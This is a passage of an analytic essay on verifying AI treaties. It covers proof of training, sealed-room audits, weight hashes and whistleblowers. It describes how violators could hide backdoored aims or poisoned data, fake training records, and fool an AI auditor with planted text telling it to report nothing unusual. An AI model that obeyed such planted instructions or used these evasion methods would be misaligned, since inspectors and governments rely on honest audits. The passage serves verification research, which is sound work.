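If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspectors check k of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

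1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The chance drops to 0.3% if only one in a million is false, so the method suits violations that leave many false records.

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. A complete inspection system would also need somebody to watch the building for other cables or radios. The gateway stops the secret export of results from the data centre, but not secret work inside it. It also doesn't restrict what people send in, so a violator might disguise poisoned training examples as customers' questions.

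### Proving where the weights came from

Even a perfect account of chip use shows only that the chips did a job of about the declared size. Inspectors also need a proof of training, which is evidence that the declared code and data produced the declared weights.

During training, the company saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, say 1,000 times. The inspectors choose some intervals at random. For each one, they load the copy from the start of the interval, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the copy from the end. If the company has faked 100 of the 1,000 intervals and the inspectors repeat 30, they have about a 96% chance of repeating at least one fake.

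Inspectors could repeat parts of the training run inside a protected facility so that the data never leaves, but this would be slow. A facility with 1,000 H100s running at 40% efficiency would need about three months to repeat 30 of the 1,000 intervals, or 3% of the run.

A company could try to cheat by joining pieces of two different training runs, or by choosing the order of its data to steer the weights. It could also write "training" code that copies finished weights from a file disguised as data. Inspectors can make this harder by having both sides generate the random starting weights and the order of the data. They can also check that each saved copy retains the text it was trained on most recently, as a model normally does during training. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers have tested these defences only a little. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists proofs of training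 among the methods that still require research and development.

Inspectors who repeat an honest training run don't get exactly the same weights, because chips may add up a long list of numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. So inspectors have to accept small differences. A violator could try to hide a change within that margin, and adding a hidden aim might take a much smaller change than the forgeries researchers have tried to catch.

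Random checks are unlikely to catch a short burst of secret training. If the company faked only one interval out of 1,000, the inspectors would have a 3% chance of choosing it. They would do better to repeat all of the last stage, when companies usually shape a model's behaviour. If fine-tuning took 10²² operations, the facility with 1,000 chips could repeat all of it in seven hours. Reinforcement learning takes longer to repeat, and the two sides can't fix the order of the data beforehand because the model produces much of it during training.

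A proof of training doesn't show that the data is harmless, because the declared documents could include a few poisoned ones. But if the violator leaves those out, the declared data won't produce the weights. To pass, it has to declare them, and inspectors can then search the data again whenever a test turns up a new lead. I think this access is the most useful thing a proof of training could add, because inspectors looking for a hidden aim do much better with the training data than with the weights alone.

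### Testing in a sealed room

The tests have to take place somewhere that protects both sides. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", in which each side controls the part it worries about. The inspectors supply the computers and guard them against tampering. The government controls the room, using metal shielding to block radio signals and searching people on their way out, so that as little information as possible leaves once the model's weights are inside.

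An alternative is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted and runs only programs that both sides have approved. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions to be available soon but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-equipped state.

The safest output from an inspection is a single yes or no. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte, and a 10-kilobyte report is one hundred-millionth of that size. Nobody could smuggle out the weights in such reports, but a single report could easily describe a valuable training method.

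A yes-or-no answer is enough to check a simple rule, such as a minimum score on an agreed test. It works much less well for finding hidden aims, because the most successful auditors in recent experiments followed leads, changed their questions and went back to the training data. Human auditors could work that way inside the room, but they would remember what they had seen. An AI auditor could do the same work, report its verdict and then have its memory wiped.

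The inspectors would want to bring their own AI auditor, since one built by the government under inspection might have been trained to overlook the aim they were looking for. The government could accept this if it controlled what information left the room. It might still try to fool the auditor, for example by adding text to the training data that instructs any AI system reading it to report nothing unusual.

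The yes-or-no format also makes a bad result hard to act on. An accused government would ask what the inspectors had found, and the inspectors couldn't answer without revealing part of the model. The accuser's own allies might not believe a result that no one could explain, especially since such a test would flag many models that had no aims against rivals.

Baker and colleagues recommend responding in stages. The inspectors first ask for an explanation, then look more closely at the suspicious part. If that doesn't settle the matter, the two sides let more information out of the room or allow more people to see the evidence, starting with the company's own employees. In an extreme case the inspectors could demand that the government switch off the chips while they investigate. The government wouldn't have to reveal everything at the start, but it would have to accept that a false alarm might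 expose some of its secrets.

### Matching the tested model to the one in use

A company could pass every test with a clean model and then sell a different one. To prevent this, the inspectors publish a hash of the weights they tested. The hash is 64 characters long under a common standard, and changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Anyone who downloads the model can check on an ordinary computer whether its hash matches. This technology already exists, costs almost nothing and reveals no secrets.

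Companies often release several versions of a model, including compressed ones that run on cheaper hardware. Each has its own hash, so inspectors would have to test each one or confirm that it came from the tested version.

A hosted model is harder to check because customers see only its answers. The inspectors can take some recorded questions and answers, run the questions through the tested weights in the sealed room, and check that the answers match. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, but the company can record the random numbers and reuse them. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible if the company also processes the questions in the same groups and uses whole-number arithmetic, which avoids the rounding problem. They estimate that storing the records would cost about 0.01% as much as running the model.

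Suppose the company switches to a tampered model only for one ministry, which sends 100 of every million requests. If inspectors check 3,200 requests at random, they have a 27% chance of including at least one from the ministry. They would need to check about 30,000 to reach 95%. But the ministry belongs to the buyer's country, so it can keep its questions and answers and give them to the country's inspectors, who can check all 100.

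This would also catch a hidden standing instruction. If the company had told the model to write weaker code for the ministry, the tested weights wouldn't reproduce the model's answers without that instruction, so the company would have to disclose it.

### How small a hidden aim can be

The RAND paper covers computing jobs that use thousands of chips for months. It says inspectors might be able to verify a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the second rule with very little computing. Adding a hidden aim also takes very little computing, so inspectors might miss it.

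Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or piece of a word. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with 6,000 examples. If a model has 100 billion weights and each example is 500 tokens long, the job takes

6 × 100 billion × 3 million = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The table compares this with the training run in the example and with limits from treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed. The times assume 40% efficiency.

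| Job | Operations | Time on one server with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| **The declared training run** | 10²⁶ | About 1,000 years |
| **Strictest proposed limit on a training run** | 10²⁴ | About 10 years |
| **Strictest proposed limit on further training of a finished model** | 10²³ | About a year |
| **Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples** | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | About 10 minutes |

The strictest of those proposals would monitor groups of chips as small as the equivalent of 16 H100s, so a single server would still go unmonitored. In the accounting example, the gap between 40% and 45% efficiency left enough spare computing for several million such fine-tuning jobs. No realistic improvement in power meters will close a gap that large.

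The tools could still help against hidden aims. To enforce a rule about exports, inspectors only have to examine the model on sale, not account for every chip in the country. A government could fine-tune the model on a hidden server, but to affect the buyer it would have to export the resulting weights, which wouldn't match the declared training record.

A treaty could therefore require the seller of any model supplied to the other country's government to provide a record that reproduces the model's weights. Baker and colleagues point out that a rule requiring a company to show that it did something is much easier to check than a claim that nobody did something anywhere. The buyer could refuse a model if its record doesn't reproduce the weights.

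The same rule could cover later changes. A company that updates its model every month can't wait three months for each inspection. But if inspectors have already approved one version, they can start from its weights and repeat only the new training. A customer that runs the model on its own computers could refuse any update whose hash doesn't match the published one. Once the customer fine-tunes the model, the published hash no longer applies, and the customer would have to keep its own record.

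A ban on training any model against the other country would be far harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to show that no such model existed, including at sites they didn't know about. Many military models are also small. A hundred gaming cards, which anyone can buy, have about the computing power of 33 H100s, and a navy could train a model to recognise a rival's ships on much less. The navy might also refuse to let inspectors test a model it had declared, because even a yes-or-no test could reveal that the model mistook one of the rival's submarines for a fishing boat.

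### Whistleblowers and spies

For models that a government doesn't declare, inspectors would depend mostly on the people who work on them. Large AI projects employ many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited more than 1,200 to Gemini.

Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could read the parts of the declaration about their own work and say whether they were true. An engineer who didn't know about a violation might still notice that the declared training data left out a file she had prepared. Rules on what employees could discuss would keep inspectors from using the visits to collect trade secrets.

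Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it within a year is 95% if 300 people know, and 5% if five do. A government that wanted to fine-tune one model could choose five people it trusted and tell everyone else that the work was routine. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, it may need even fewer people.

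The employees would also have to trust a foreign inspector with their freedom. A Chinese engineer who told Americans about a secret order could face prosecution for espionage, and so could an American who told the Chinese about a classified project. The two governments could promise to protect whistleblowers, but a government already breaking the treaty might break that promise too. Baker and colleagues mention rewards and asylum as further incentives. Asylum would help only an engineer who could get out of the country, and it might not help her family.

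Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other government's permission. They might find a written order, recruit someone who worked on the model or break into the developer's computers. But the security that protects the model's weights from thieves also keeps out spies. An agency that found an order might be unable to publish it without exposing its source, so other countries would have to take its word.

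National intelligence agencies have often told nuclear inspectors where to look. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant near Qom, and inspectors visited it the next month. The plant was a large construction project inside a mountain, and Western agencies had watched it for years. They couldn't detect ten minutes of fine-tuning by watching a construction site, so they would probably need a source among the few people who knew about it.
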